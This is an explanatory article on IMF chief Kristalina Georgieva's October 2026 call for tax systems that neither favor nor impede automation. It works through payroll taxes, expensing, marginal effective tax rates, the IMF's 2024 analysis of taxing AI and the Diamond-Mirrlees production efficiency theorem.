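# Georgieva's October 2026 call for tax systems that neither favor nor impede automation

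## What Georgieva wrote, and the tax terms needed to follow it

Automation means using machines or software, including AI, for tasks that people did before. Taxes affect a firm's decision to automate because governments tax workers and machines differently. A firm pays taxes on the wages of the people it hires, while for a machine it pays tax on the profit the machine earns, after deducting as much of the machine's cost as the law allows. If one is taxed more heavily than the other, a firm may choose a machine that does the job no better than a person, or keep a person where a machine would do better.

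In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva advised governments to calibrate their tax systems so as not to favor or impede automation excessively. She is the managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and advises its member countries on economic policy. Her advice appeared in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), an article on the IMF's blog. Economists disagree on the subject. Some would tax business investment lightly, including investment in machines, while others would tax automation to slow it. A third group is less concerned with machines and wants governments to rely less on taxes on work. These groups disagree partly about facts, including whether a tax break on equipment leads firms to replace workers at all.

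### The article of 15 October

Georgieva alone wrote the article, which she published during the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. Tax is a small part of the article. She expects investment in AI to exceed what went into the railroads, the electricity grid and the internet, and thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. She also worries about how the boom is financed, because the largest data-center companies borrow heavily and invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from them.

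She groups her advice to governments under three principles: safeguard macroeconomic and financial stability, enable adoption and innovation, and support workers and create opportunities. She mentions taxes in three places. In discussing stability, she warns that AI may raise growth and still erode the tax base, which is the income, spending or wealth that a government taxes. In discussing innovation, she asks for more modern tax systems, so that new firms can start and failing ones can close more easily.

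The line on automation is one of several measures for workers, along with training in AI skills, unemployment insurance, retraining programs, and labor markets flexible enough for firms to recruit the people they need. In the IMF's outline of the article, it reads, "Calibrate tax systems so they do not excessively favor or impede automation." The outline puts Georgieva's own sentences in quotation marks but not this line, so it is safer to treat the wording as the IMF's summary of her advice.

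With that caution, the word "excessively" matters because it makes Georgieva's request weaker than a call for strictly neutral tax treatment. Strict neutrality means tax rules that leave a firm's choice between a worker and a machine as it would be without taxes, though what such rules would look like is disputed. A government with a modest tax break for machinery could claim to follow her advice, and so could one with a small robot tax, which is a tax aimed specifically at machines or software that replace workers. She does not name any tax, rate or country in that line, or indicate which way present tax systems lean.

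Georgieva's October call opposes both tax systems that favor automation and those that impede it. In a February speech in Dubai, reprinted in Global Issues' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries’ Preparedness* (2026), she had warned only against tax systems that encourage automation at people's expense. Three weeks after the Bangkok meetings, Mann reported in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (2026) that the IMF was not proposing a tax on AI but wanted tax systems to adapt.

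Georgieva writes that it is too early to predict AI's toll on employment and that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". She cites IMF research that finds some exposure to AI in roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies, though exposure does not mean that a job will be lost. She does expect the nature of work to change faster. In Asia and the Pacific, according to a finding she cites, employers' demand has fallen about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while demand for workers who can use AI has grown. By her own account, then, adjusting taxes now would be preparation rather than a response to job losses already observed.

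### Her other remarks in Bangkok

Three days earlier, on 12 October, she had sounded more alarmed. "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless," she said, as quoted in The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). The newspaper summarized her warning as a risk that AI will tilt the economy toward capital (machines, software, buildings and the firms that own them) and away from labor (people's work). ПРАЙМ's *Рынок труда находится под медленно надвигающейся угрозой* (2026), a Russian agency's digest of Bloomberg's report, gives more of her reasoning. Georgieva said that AI was already reducing demand for people who do routine, repetitive tasks, while low-paid jobs, such as those in construction, were increasing. Because labor is the main source of tax revenue, she said, a shift toward capital could leave governments with less.

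Georgieva's remarks at a panel on 16 October help reconcile this with the phrase "no apparent impact" from the day before. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that she described three trends from an IMF study: about 10 percent of jobs might change or be new, repetitive work would disappear, and people who had gained from the investment boom would spend money on services, creating jobs there. She called the net effect positive, but added that services do not pay much, and gave the example of young people serving coffee who would once have gone into routine professional work. These statements are consistent if the number of jobs stays up while their quality falls. That would still be bad for a finance ministry, because people in lower-paid jobs pay less income tax.

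Strained public finances made the point more pressing. At her press briefing on 14 October, she told governments that their most urgent task was to repair their budgets, partly by raising more revenue, according to ThaiPublica's *IMF จี้ทั่วโลกเร่งซ่อม "ฐานะการคลัง* (2026). Two days later, in her speech to the IMF's governors, she said heavy public debt had reduced countries' room for maneuver, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

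The reports of that week do not show Georgieva claiming that tax codes burden labor more than capital, though readers could easily attribute that claim to her. It is absent from the IMF's outline of her article, from ПРАЙМ's digest of the tsunami remarks, and from the accounts of the 16 October panel by Kurtenbach and by Reuters, whose story ran as AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). She said that governments get most of their revenue from labor, which is a different claim. A country could tax wages and profits at the same rate and still raise most of its money from wages, because wages make up most of its income.

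Other people came closer to the claim. The IMF's *Schedule* for the meetings includes a 14 October session called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era", which covers labor versus capital taxation. The listed speakers do not include Georgieva, but they do include Adrian Brown, head of the Windfall Trust, which studies what AI may do to public finances. According to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (2026), Brown told the session that taxes on capital bring in only about 15 percent of government revenue on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He argued that when a firm replaces staff with AI, money that used to be paid as wages becomes a return on capital, which is taxed under different rules, and some of it may go to an AI developer abroad.

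His organization modeled a case in which AI displaces about 30 percent of workers within ten years. Government revenue in OECD countries falls by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent counting profits that move abroad. Extra welfare spending brings the total strain on budgets into double digits. These results give a sense of scale, but they all depend on the assumed 30 percent displacement, and the model does not estimate how likely that is.

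The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*, published on 22 October 2026, makes the claim explicitly. The center puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. It bases its argument on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. Georgieva has no part in the argument.

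### Taxes on a worker

Whether a tax system favors automation depends on how two different sets of taxes compare, and each set has its own terms. The figures in the examples below are invented.

A **payroll tax** is a tax or social security contribution charged on wages and paid by the employer, the employee or both. Suppose an insurance company pays a claims clerk a wage of $50,000 a year. If the employer's share of the tax is 20 percent of the wage and the clerk's share is 6 percent, the company owes $10,000 and the clerk owes $3,000. The clerk therefore costs the company $60,000 a year.

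The clerk also owes $5,000 in income tax, and so takes home $42,000. The **labor tax wedge** is the share of the employer's total cost that goes to income and payroll taxes. For the clerk, that is $18,000 of $60,000, or 30 percent.

If a software company offers to do the clerk's work for $50,000 a year, with no tax advantage or penalty for the software, the insurer saves $10,000 by accepting. Without taxes on labor, the same $42,000 in take-home pay would cost the insurer only $42,000, so the clerk would be cheaper than the software and the insurer would turn down the offer.

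The example assumes that the clerk's take-home pay would be the same either way. If employers pass payroll taxes on to staff through lower wages, as they may over time, the taxes add less to the cost of hiring. Part of the payroll tax may also fund the clerk's pension. The more the clerk values that pension as pay, the more a 30 percent wedge overstates the burden.

### Taxes on a machine

A firm pays profit tax on its revenue minus its costs. Wages count as a cost in the year the firm pays them. A machine lasts for years, so the law has to specify when its cost counts.

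Tax systems traditionally account for the cost of a long-lived asset through a **depreciation allowance**, a yearly deduction from taxable profit. If a machine costs $60,000 and the law spreads that evenly over five years, the firm deducts $12,000 a year. With a profit tax of 25 percent, this saves the firm $3,000 a year, or $15,000 in all.

Under **expensing**, the firm deducts the whole $60,000 in the year it buys the machine and saves the $15,000 at once. The total saving is the same, but it is worth more because it comes sooner. At an interest rate of 8 percent, five yearly savings of $3,000, starting in the year of purchase, are worth about $12,900 on the day the firm buys the machine, so expensing is worth about $2,100 more.

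To compare such rules, economists use the **marginal effective tax rate**, the share of the pre-tax return that taxes take, after all deductions and credits, on an investment that is only just worth making. It therefore bears on whether a firm buys one more machine. It can be very different from the tax rate written in the law, as the example of a very simple machine shows.

The machine costs $100 and wears out after a year. The owners pay for it with their own money and want a return of 6 percent, which they could get elsewhere. The profit tax is again 25 percent. Suppose first that the firm can deduct the $100 only at the end of the year. Then the machine has to bring in $108. The taxable profit is $8, the tax is $2, and the owners keep the $6 they wanted. The marginal effective tax rate is $2 out of $8, or 25 percent.

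Under expensing, the firm deducts the $100 on the day of purchase and saves $25 in tax, provided it has other profits to set the deduction against. The owners therefore put in only $75. To earn 6 percent, they now need the machine to return $106 at the end of the year, because a quarter of that goes in tax and the remaining $79.50 is 6 percent more than $75. The machine earns 6 percent both before and after tax, so the marginal effective tax rate is zero, although the profit tax rate is 25 percent. If the firm also borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest, the marginal effective rate falls below zero, which means the tax system subsidizes the purchase.

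The government can still collect tax on capital when the rate on the marginal machine is zero. Suppose the firm has a patent that lets the same $100 machine bring in $120. Since $106 would have been enough to justify buying it, the other $14 is **economic rent**, profit above the return needed to make an investment worthwhile. With expensing, the government gives up $25 at the start and collects $30 at the end. At 6 percent, its $25 would have grown to $26.50, so it comes out $3.50 ahead, a quarter of the rent. A country can thus raise substantial revenue from very profitable firms while adding nothing to the cost of an ordinary machine.

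### Labor's part of national income

The **labor share** is the share of national income paid to workers. If national income is $100 and workers are paid $60 of it, the labor share is 60 percent. The "tilt" in Georgieva's warning of 12 October is a fall in this share.

If an economy has $60 of labor income taxed at 30 percent and $40 of capital income taxed at 15 percent, the government collects $18 and $6, or $24 in total. If automation then moves $10 from wages to profits and total income stays at $100, the government collects $15 and $7.50, or $22.50 in total. If both kinds of income were taxed at 24 percent, the same shift would not change revenue, as long as the profits stayed in the country. Georgieva's worry about revenue therefore depends on profits either yielding less tax per dollar than wages or leaving the country. Growth could offset the loss. In this example, capital income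 would have to rise by another $10 to bring revenue back to $24.

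## The IMF's case for neither favoring nor impeding automation

Georgieva's position on automation condenses advice that IMF economists had developed two years earlier. Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, asked whether tax systems had given firms "excessive incentives for automation" and whether governments should tax automation to protect workers. The paper is a staff discussion note, so it gives the views of its seven authors, not those of the IMF's management or Executive Board. The IMF published a shorter version for a wider audience the same month in a blog article, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024).

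The IMF argued that governments should not put a special tax on AI, but that those with generous tax breaks for software and computers should reconsider them. Both recommendations follow from the rule that taxes should not steer firms toward one kind of investment and away from another.

### Why the IMF's economists reject a special tax on AI

The rule comes from the theory of production efficiency, a state in which rearranging inputs could not yield more output. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should leave production efficient even when every tax available to it distorts behavior. If a tax on machines leads a firm to do by hand what a machine would do for less, the economy produces less. The government would do better to let the firm buy the machine and tax incomes or spending to help whoever lost out. For investment,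 the usual reading is that every kind of asset should face the same marginal effective tax rate. Special tax breaks for AI violate that rule, as would a special tax on it.

Brollo and colleagues treat the rule as provisional and consider two reasons for taxing automation. First, a firm that lays off workers does not pay for the months they spend looking for work or for most of their unemployment benefits, so it may automate more than is good for society. Second, a tax might support the pay of workers whom machines would replace. Several models of robot taxes build on these reasons. Brollo and colleagues doubt that the second reason carries over to generative AI. Robots mostly took over routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale, so protecting those jobs narrows the pay gap with the top but widens the gap with the bottom. Generative AI may affect so many skill levels that the same reasoning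 could justify a subsidy as easily as a tax.

They take the argument about layoffs more seriously, and tested it in a model economy with two sectors. Firms in both sectors hire workers and use ordinary capital, along with automated capital that can do workers' jobs. In one sector, the automated capital becomes 300 percent more productive by 2030, and employment falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Wages end up about 15 percent higher, because the economy as a whole has become more productive, and the other sector takes on more people. During the transition, however, workers who have to change sectors are unemployed for a time, and their new employers have to retrain them.

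The authors then compared two ways for the model's government to fund unemployment benefits during the transition, a temporary tax on automated capital and a temporary tax on wages. Under the automation tax, unemployment rose less, but wages over the 15 years were lower on average because firms were less productive. Which tax left people better off depended on how costly it was for workers to change sectors. If the cost was modest, the automation tax did more harm than good. If it was high, the automation tax was the better choice, even for a government that placed no value on redistribution.

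This is a large concession from economists who advise against taxing AI. They also say that the case for a tax grows stronger if generative AI disrupts work faster and more deeply than earlier automation did. But the result is limited to how a government should pay for unemployment benefits. The model compares a tax on automation with a tax on wages, which has its own drawbacks, so it leaves open whether a government should tax automation when it does not need the money. In the model, only one sector can automate, so displaced workers can move to the other. If AI automated both at once, the result might be different.

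Brollo and colleagues oppose a tax on labor-replacing technology mainly because it would be hard to apply. The law would have to identify that technology, but tax codes sort assets by features such as how long they last, which reveal little about whether they replace workers. A hospital might use the same language model to manage with fewer typists or to let its doctors see more patients. If the law taxed one kind of software more than a similar kind, firms would have a reason to relabel what they bought. They could also avoid the tax by running their AI from another country. A badly targeted tax would therefore raise the cost of tools that help workers and miss some that replace them.

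The IMF's blog article adds that a chatbot cannot pay a tax and "only people can do that." The cost of a tax on AI must fall on some mix of owners, customers and workers, and the government cannot easily control the mix. This is equally true of the corporate income tax, which the article recommends strengthening. A better objection is that it is hard to identify the right machines to tax, because this problem is specific to a tax on AI.

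### Helping workers directly

The IMF's economists also think that generous unemployment insurance is a better way to protect workers than impeding automation. Brollo and colleagues studied local labor markets in the United States between 2000 and 2007, when industrial robots were spreading, and compared states with more and less generous unemployment insurance. Robots pushed wages down by about two-thirds less in the more generous states. Their explanation is that people with better benefits could wait for a job that suited their skills.

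The number of jobs lost, however, did not depend on how generous the insurance was. The study is therefore encouraging for governments worried mainly about the quality of people's next jobs, but not for those worried about the number of jobs. It controlled for differences in demographics, manufacturing, routine work and competition from Chinese imports, though states with generous benefits may differ from the rest in other ways. In the study's model economy, the best insurance scheme became more generous when unemployment rose and then returned to normal, because permanently higher benefits weakened the incentive to look for work.

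If insurance and retraining can deal with much of the harm, the tax system does not have to and can keep treating investments alike.

### Which countries favor automation and which discourage it

Current tax systems treat some investments more favorably than others. To see which ones they favor, Brollo and colleagues compared the marginal effective tax rates on purchased software, computer hardware and acquired intellectual property, such as patents, with the rate on buildings. Buildings are the benchmark because an office makes the people in it more productive without replacing them.

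Software is the clearest case of an asset that replaces people. The paper cites an estimate of 1.7 for its elasticity of substitution with labor, which means that when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to software, firms use about 1.7 percent more software per unit of labor. Hardware has tended to replace low-skilled workers and complement high-skilled ones. Machinery tends to complement labor in the studies the paper cites, and it is left out of the comparison.

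The rates for software and hardware come from the OECD and run from 2017 to 2022, with 85 economies in the ranking for 2022. Those for intellectual property come from ZEW, a German research institute, and cover 34 countries from 1998 to 2020. Both organizations calculate how a country's tax rules would affect a standard investment. The analysis uses the rates for a firm that invests its owners' money, which exclude the extra advantage of deducting interest on a loan.

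Most economies taxed software and hardware more heavily than buildings. Exceptions included Germany, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States. Developing economies were especially likely to discourage purchases of software and hardware. Almost all economies treated intellectual property favorably, probably because governments hope that innovation will benefit more than the firm that pays for it. By this measure, the common complaint that the tax code favors automation is true of software and computers in only a minority of countries, though that minority includes some of the world's largest economies.

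Some countries had also moved further in that direction. The United States allowed full expensing of software and hardware from 2018, and Germany did much the same in 2021. Among countries that changed their rules between 2017 and 2022, the median improvement in tax treatment relative to buildings was about 0.8 percentage points for software and 3 points for hardware. Brollo and colleagues write only that such reforms "may have incentivized automation", and their tax data cannot show whether firms responded.

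An example with invented figures shows why the same rule leads to opposite advice. Suppose a rich country and a poor country both tax returns on buildings at 20 percent, but the rich country taxes returns on software at 5 percent and the poor country taxes them at 35 percent.

| | Return before tax | Tax rate | Return after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country, building | 11% | 20% | 8.8% |
| Rich country, software | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
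| Poor country, building | 11% | 20% | 8.8% |
| Poor country, software | 12% | 35% | 7.8% |

In the rich country, a firm chooses the software although the building would produce more, while in the poor country, a firm chooses the building although the software would produce more. If both countries taxed software at 20 percent, both firms would make the more productive choice. The rich country would have to raise its software tax to reach that rate, and the poor country would have to cut its own.

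The urgency of each reform depends on how AI affects jobs. Brollo and colleagues consider tax breaks for labor-replacing assets most harmful if AI displaces workers quickly, and extra taxes on those assets most harmful if the disruption is mild. They also note that an extra tax on software can "mimic an automation tax". A poor country that followed their advice would thus give up a tax that, according to their model, might help in a severe disruption.

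The case for lowering the tax anyway is that developing countries have fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI and need investment to catch up. But workers who lose their jobs there have less protection. Almost half of the unemployed in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, while in most developing economies very few do. This suggests that developing countries should extend their safety nets before, or at least while, they make software cheaper. The recommendations include expanding cash assistance with the help of digital technology, but they do not make the tax reform wait for it.

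### Software compared with buildings, or with workers

Taxing software and buildings equally does not ensure that software and workers are taxed equally. The insurance company with the claims clerk compares the cost of software with the cost of the clerk, including $10,000 in payroll tax. The tax rate on its offices hardly matters to that choice, and a comparison of the taxes on software and buildings leaves out the $10,000. A country could tax software more heavily than buildings and still tax it far more lightly than labor.

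For labor and capital as a whole, Brollo and colleagues use a cruder measure, the average tax rate, which is the tax collected on each kind of income divided by the amount of that income. In the early 1980s, advanced economies taxed labor and capital at similar average rates, but by 2018 the rate on labor was almost 10 percentage points higher. In developing economies, where fewer people pay personal income tax, the rate on capital is generally higher. The contrast between rich and poor countries therefore appears on this measure too. However, an average rate covers all capital income, including economic rent, so it is a poor guide to whether one more machine is worth buying.

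They also found that in advanced economies, a cut of one percentage point in the corporate tax rate was associated with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the labor share. They estimate that corporate tax cuts and small increases in top personal tax rates together lowered the labor share by 0.58 percentage points between 2005 and 2018. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weak. The corporate tax result is statistically significant only at the lenient 90 percent level, and it disappears when the sample includes emerging economies. Part of it may come from self-employed people who report their earnings as profit when profit is taxed less.

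Brollo and colleagues therefore conclude that advanced economies should tax capital income more. This is hard to reconcile with a refusal to penalize automation unless one distinguishes taxing the marginal machine from taxing the very profitable firm. They would raise more from excess profits, capital gains and wealth hidden abroad. The IMF's October 2026 Fiscal Monitor takes the same approach, favoring immediate deduction of investment costs together with taxes on economic rents, as Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*. This is compatible with the 2024 criticism of tax breaks if firms can deduct the cost of buildings as quickly as that of software, because expensing software alone would favor software over buildings.

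### From the 2024 note to November 2026

In her February 2026 speech in Dubai, Georgieva repeated only the part of this advice that suits advanced economies. In her October article, she returned to the concern for countries whose taxes hold automation back.

This does not indicate a change of policy. One line in a speech is too short to distinguish between groups of countries, and IMF economists continued to argue against a tax on AI during the year. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) called taxes aimed at AI ill-suited to the purpose because people end up bearing the burden, and urged governments to tax the rents of the digital economy instead.

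Others the IMF consulted were more open to the idea. Late in 2025 it held a closed simulation in Washington with about 50 specialists in finance and technology, including some from Google DeepMind and the Federal Reserve Board. According to InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу ШІ для економіки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report, the ways participants saw to replace lost revenue included taxes on AI use or computing power and higher taxes on wealth, luxury goods and consumption. This is probably the exercise that IMF staff drew on in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), written under the guidance of Era Dabla-Norris, who had also co-led the 2024 note.

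The idea came up again at the Bangkok meetings, where participants debated taxes on chips, computing power and AI services. Bangkokbiznews wrote that a tax that slows the replacement of workers may protect jobs but delays gains in productivity and wages, a trade-off similar to the one in the 2024 model.

The IMF still did not adopt the idea. The position Mann reported in November differs from the 2024 note mainly in emphasis. Brollo and colleagues had already warned of lost revenue, but they criticized tax breaks mostly over lost jobs, whereas the reason Mann gave for adapting tax systems was that AI may shrink taxable income.

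### Neutrality when the harm is unknown

Diamond and Mirrlees's result makes neutral treatment the best policy only under conditions that Brollo and colleagues do not believe hold. In their model, workers cannot move freely between jobs, and the better policy depends on how hard it is for them to move. Nobody knows how hard that will be with AI. Neutrality is therefore closer to a default than to an optimum they have derived for real conditions.

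Uncertainty alone does not justify neutrality. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small automation tax would cost a country $1 billion if the disruption is mild and save it $4 billion if the disruption is severe. On average, the tax is worth having if the chance of severe disruption is above 20 percent. If the tax would instead cost $4 billion and save $1 billion, that chance would have to be above 80 percent. Any defense of neutrality based on uncertainty therefore needs some view of how large the costs and savings are and how likely each outcome is, but Brollo and colleagues put no probabilities on their scenarios.

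A stronger defense of neutrality is that governments need to know less to apply it. To tax automation well, a government has to know which software replaces people and how much harm that does. To end a tax break for software, it only has to treat software like other assets, without deciding whether a hospital's language model replaces typists or helps doctors. It may still end up with too much or too little automation, but it avoids paying firms to replace workers or taxing tools that make workers more productive.

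Governments can also wait. The tax that helps in the 2024 model is temporary, and a country could introduce one if large-scale displacement began. Georgieva said in October that AI has had no apparent impact on the job market so far, which supports waiting as long as harm builds slowly enough for governments to respond. But Brollo and colleagues themselves expect generative AI to spread much faster than steam engines, electricity or early computers did. If a legislature took two years to agree on which software to tax, many layoffs could happen before the tax took effect.

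## The case for taxing business investment lightly

The IMF's economists treat neutrality as a default that severe disruption might overturn. Those who favor taxing business investment lightly are more firmly committed to it. They argue that taxes should add nothing to the cost of an ordinary machine, whether or not it replaces workers, and that a government following this rule does not subsidize automation. In their view, a tax on the things firms buy from each other wastes resources, and a tax on the ordinary return on saving penalizes people for spending their money later.

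### The production efficiency theorem

The argument about waste rests on the 1971 result behind the IMF's rule. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees considered a government that cannot assign each person a payment or charge independent of what that person does. They showed that production efficiency generally remains desirable if such a government sets its other taxes well, although economists already knew that efficiency may no longer be desirable when the ideal outcome is out of reach.

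A hypothetical bakery shows why. Making 1,000 loaves by hand takes 50 hours of work at $20 an hour, or $1,000. With a mixer, the bakery needs only 25 hours of work, costing $500, and pays $400 to use the mixer, which reflects 20 hours of work by the people who built it. The bread now costs $900 and takes 45 hours of work in total instead of 50. Competition keeps the price at cost, 90 cents a loaf.

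A tax on the mixer can at best do as well as a tax on bread. Suppose the government puts a $150 tax on the mixer. The bakery goes back to kneading by hand, the price of bread rises to $1 a loaf, and the government collects nothing. With a tax of 10 cents a loaf instead, customers would pay the same $1, but the bakery would keep its mixer and the government would collect $100. If the mixer tax were only $50, the bakery would keep the mixer, the price would rise to 95 cents, and the government would collect $50, exactly as with a tax of 5 cents a loaf.

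The general proof has to cover many goods and many people, some of whom the government wants to help more than others. It runs as follows:

1. People's welfare depends on the prices they pay and the take-home wages they earn. The prices that firms charge each other matter to them only through those prices and wages.
2. The government can tax or subsidize every good and every kind of work. It can therefore choose the prices and wages that people face separately from those that firms face.
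3. Suppose it has chosen the best possible prices and wages for people, yet production is inefficient. The economy could then produce more from the same inputs.
4. The government could use that slack to lower slightly the price of something that households buy but never sell, such as electricity. Some people would gain and nobody would lose. Households would change what they buy a little, and the slack would cover the difference.
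5. The original prices were therefore not the best possible, and production at the true optimum must be efficient.

The fourth step would work equally well with a small equal payment to every household instead of cheaper electricity. The proof still holds if the government wants to redistribute, because it does so through the prices and wages that people face. If the government wants bakers to earn more, it can top up their wages. Making mixers expensive would leave it with less to spend on the top-up.

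Later economists simplified and extended the result. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026), in *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, model an economy in which some firms make materials and others combine them with labor to make a final product. The government needs revenue and may tax consumption, labor and materials. The best tax on materials is zero, even if the government is not trying to maximize people's welfare. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008), in *Political Economy of Intermediate Goods Taxation*, found that the theorem also holds when self-interested politicians set taxes and cannot commit to future policies. Daron Acemoglu's later work supports the complaint that the US tax code favors machines, so economists can accept the theorem and still doubt that present taxes satisfy it.

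Many governments already apply the rule in their value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that firms collect at each stage of production. *The Art of Taxation* (Baer and de Mooij, 2026) attributes the efficiency of VAT partly to firms being able to deduct the tax they pay on inputs. For example, a bakery can reclaim the VAT it paid on its mixer, but its customers cannot do the same for the bread they buy.

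### What the theorem assumes

Under the theorem, governments can still tax labor, even though it is also an input, because households sell it, whereas firms sell mixers to other firms. A general tax on labor also need not push the bakery toward the mixer, because the mixer's builders pay the tax too. If the tax raises the cost of an hour's work from $20 to $25, bread costs $1,250 made by hand and $1,125 made with the mixer, so using the mixer is still 10 percent cheaper, as it was before the tax.

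It is harder to accept Diamond and Mirrlees's assumption that the government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every type of labor. A tax office sees a person's income but often not which skills earned it, so it cannot easily top up bakers' wages without doing the same for other people on the same pay. Jacquet and Lehmann question the theorem because AI and robotics change what people earn before taxes and benefits, and several models of robot taxes start from the same difficulty.

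The theorem also requires that firms make no pure profit or that the government takes all of it. Otherwise a tax on an input might reach profits that other taxes miss. Myles (1989), in *Imperfect Competition and the Taxation of Intermediate Goods*, found that whether the result holds without perfect competition depends on how costs change with scale and how firms combine their inputs. This is relevant to AI if a few developers can charge well above cost.

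Finally, the model assumes that every market clears, so a baker who loses hours to the mixer immediately finds other work at the going wage. The 2024 IMF model dropped this assumption, and a temporary tax on automation then did better than a wage tax when changing sectors was hard enough. The theorem is therefore most convincing as an argument against a permanent tax on machines in an economy where displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

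### Why advocates would exempt the normal return

Diamond and Mirrlees's result rules out taxes on what firms buy from each other, but not taxes on what households earn by lending to firms or owning them, because the government in their model may tax any transaction between households and firms. A profit tax that fell equally on every kind of investment would act much like a tax on savers, and production could still be efficient. Advocates of a zero tax rate on the marginal machine therefore need a separate argument about saving.

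The argument concerns the normal return, which is the least an investment must earn to be worth making. In the earlier example of a one-year machine, this was the 6 percent the owners could get elsewhere. Consider two people who earn the same wages, pay the same tax on them and have $1,000 left. One spends the money now. The other invests it at 6 percent and pays a 25 percent tax on the return each year, so the money grows at 4.5 percent.

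| Years before spending | Savings without the tax | Savings with the tax | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,060 | $1,045 | 1.4% |
| 10 | $1,791 | $1,553 | 13% |
| 30 | $5,743 | $3,745 | 35% |

For the saver, the tax works like a sales tax that rises the longer she waits to spend. Advocates see no reason to tax her more than her colleague, who earned the same amount but spent it sooner. They add that if people save less in response, firms have less money for equipment, and workers who would have used it produce and earn less.

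A tax on economic rent avoids both problems, since the firm with the patent would still buy its machine even if the government took part of the extra $14. A profit tax with expensing falls only on rents, so advocates of expensing can accept a high tax rate on profits.

The argument about saving is weaker than the one about inputs. Under the theorem, bread today and bread in thirty years are different goods, and the government need not tax them at the same rate. Diamond and Mirrlees also considered people who can save but cannot borrow. If such people want to borrow, money now is worth more to them than money later, and this changes which taxes are best. The example of the two colleagues also leaves out inherited wealth, on which the owner may never have paid wage tax. And if automation made the normal return on machines a much larger part of national income, exempting it would shift more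 of the tax burden onto wages, spending and rents.

### The Fiscal Monitor's estimates

On 5 October 2026, ten days before Georgieva's article, the IMF made the case for lighter taxes on investment in *Taxing Better to Boost Growth*, part of its Fiscal Monitor, a regular report on public finances. Rodrigo Valdés, who heads the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, described the aim as stronger growth "without sacrificing revenues" in *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026).

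Lawder reported that typical corporate income taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 percent on average across groups of countries, partly because firms cannot fully recover what they invest. Economists use "cost of capital" in two ways. It can mean the return an investment must earn before tax, so that a required return of 6 percent would rise to about 7 percent. It can also mean the **user cost of capital**, a firm's annual cost of using a machine, including financing, wear and tax. A machine that would cost $10,000 a year to use would then cost $11,500 to $12,000. A 15 percent increase implies a heavier tax under the second meaning, because the user cost includes wear as well as the required return.

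The IMF estimated that if countries let firms deduct investment costs immediately and kept taxing rents, the capital stock (the machines, buildings, software and other assets that firms use) would in the long run be 6.4 percent larger in advanced economies and 8.2 percent larger in low-income developing ones. Output could rise by 2.1 to 2.7 percent.

If the lower output figure is for the advanced economies and the higher one is for the low-income countries, output rises in both groups by about a third as much as capital. A textbook model gives the same ratio when capital earns a third of national income and employment does not change. In that model, more capital makes each worker more productive and raises wages, and machines do not permanently replace any group of workers. If the IMF's estimates come from a model like this, they measure the gain from investment but cannot show how much of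 that investment would involve replacing people.

Under the reform, governments give up revenue at the start and recover it later. In the earlier example of a $60,000 machine, a firm that deducts the whole cost at once pays $12,000 less tax in the first year than it would with deductions spread over five years, and $3,000 more in each of the next four. The first-year loss matters for a country that is already borrowing heavily. In another study published that week, the IMF warned that debt-financed tax cuts push up interest rates worldwide and crowd out investment in other countries, according to Anadolu Agency's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. A country that borrowed to pay for the reform could therefore increase its own investment partly by reducing investment elsewhere.

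According to the Fiscal Monitor, countries could raise welfare by the equivalent of 0.26 percent of GDP on average, and by up to 0.8 percent, if they limited VAT exemptions and gave firms full credit for the VAT on their inputs. Countries with relatively strong tax administrations also collect 1.7 percentage points of GDP more than those with relatively weak ones. This comparison suggests that governments have ways to pay for expensing without raising tax rates, although better administration would not necessarily raise the same amount everywhere.

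### Cheaper machines and Georgieva's warning

The IMF thus recommended a reform that makes machines cheaper in the same month that it warned governments against favoring automation too much. The two positions are compatible if expensing only removes a penalty on machines. As the one-year machine example showed, a profit tax with expensing does not change the return an ordinary machine has to earn.

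Immediate deduction treats machines and wages alike, because a firm deducts each dollar when it spends it. Critics say the timing favors machines. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a US research group, notes that a company can generally deduct a $500,000 machine immediately, whereas a company that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years deducts the wages over ten years. But the second company also spends the money over ten years. Spreading a machine's deductions over several years favors wages. With deductions over five years, the tax savings on the $60,000 machine were worth about $12,900, or 21.5 percent of its price, while a firm always saves 25 percent on wages.

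ITEP's objection is stronger when the firm borrows. A company that buys a machine with a ten-year loan, then deducts the full price in the first year and the interest as well, does get a better deal than one that employs a person. Expensing is therefore neutral only if it replaces the interest deduction.

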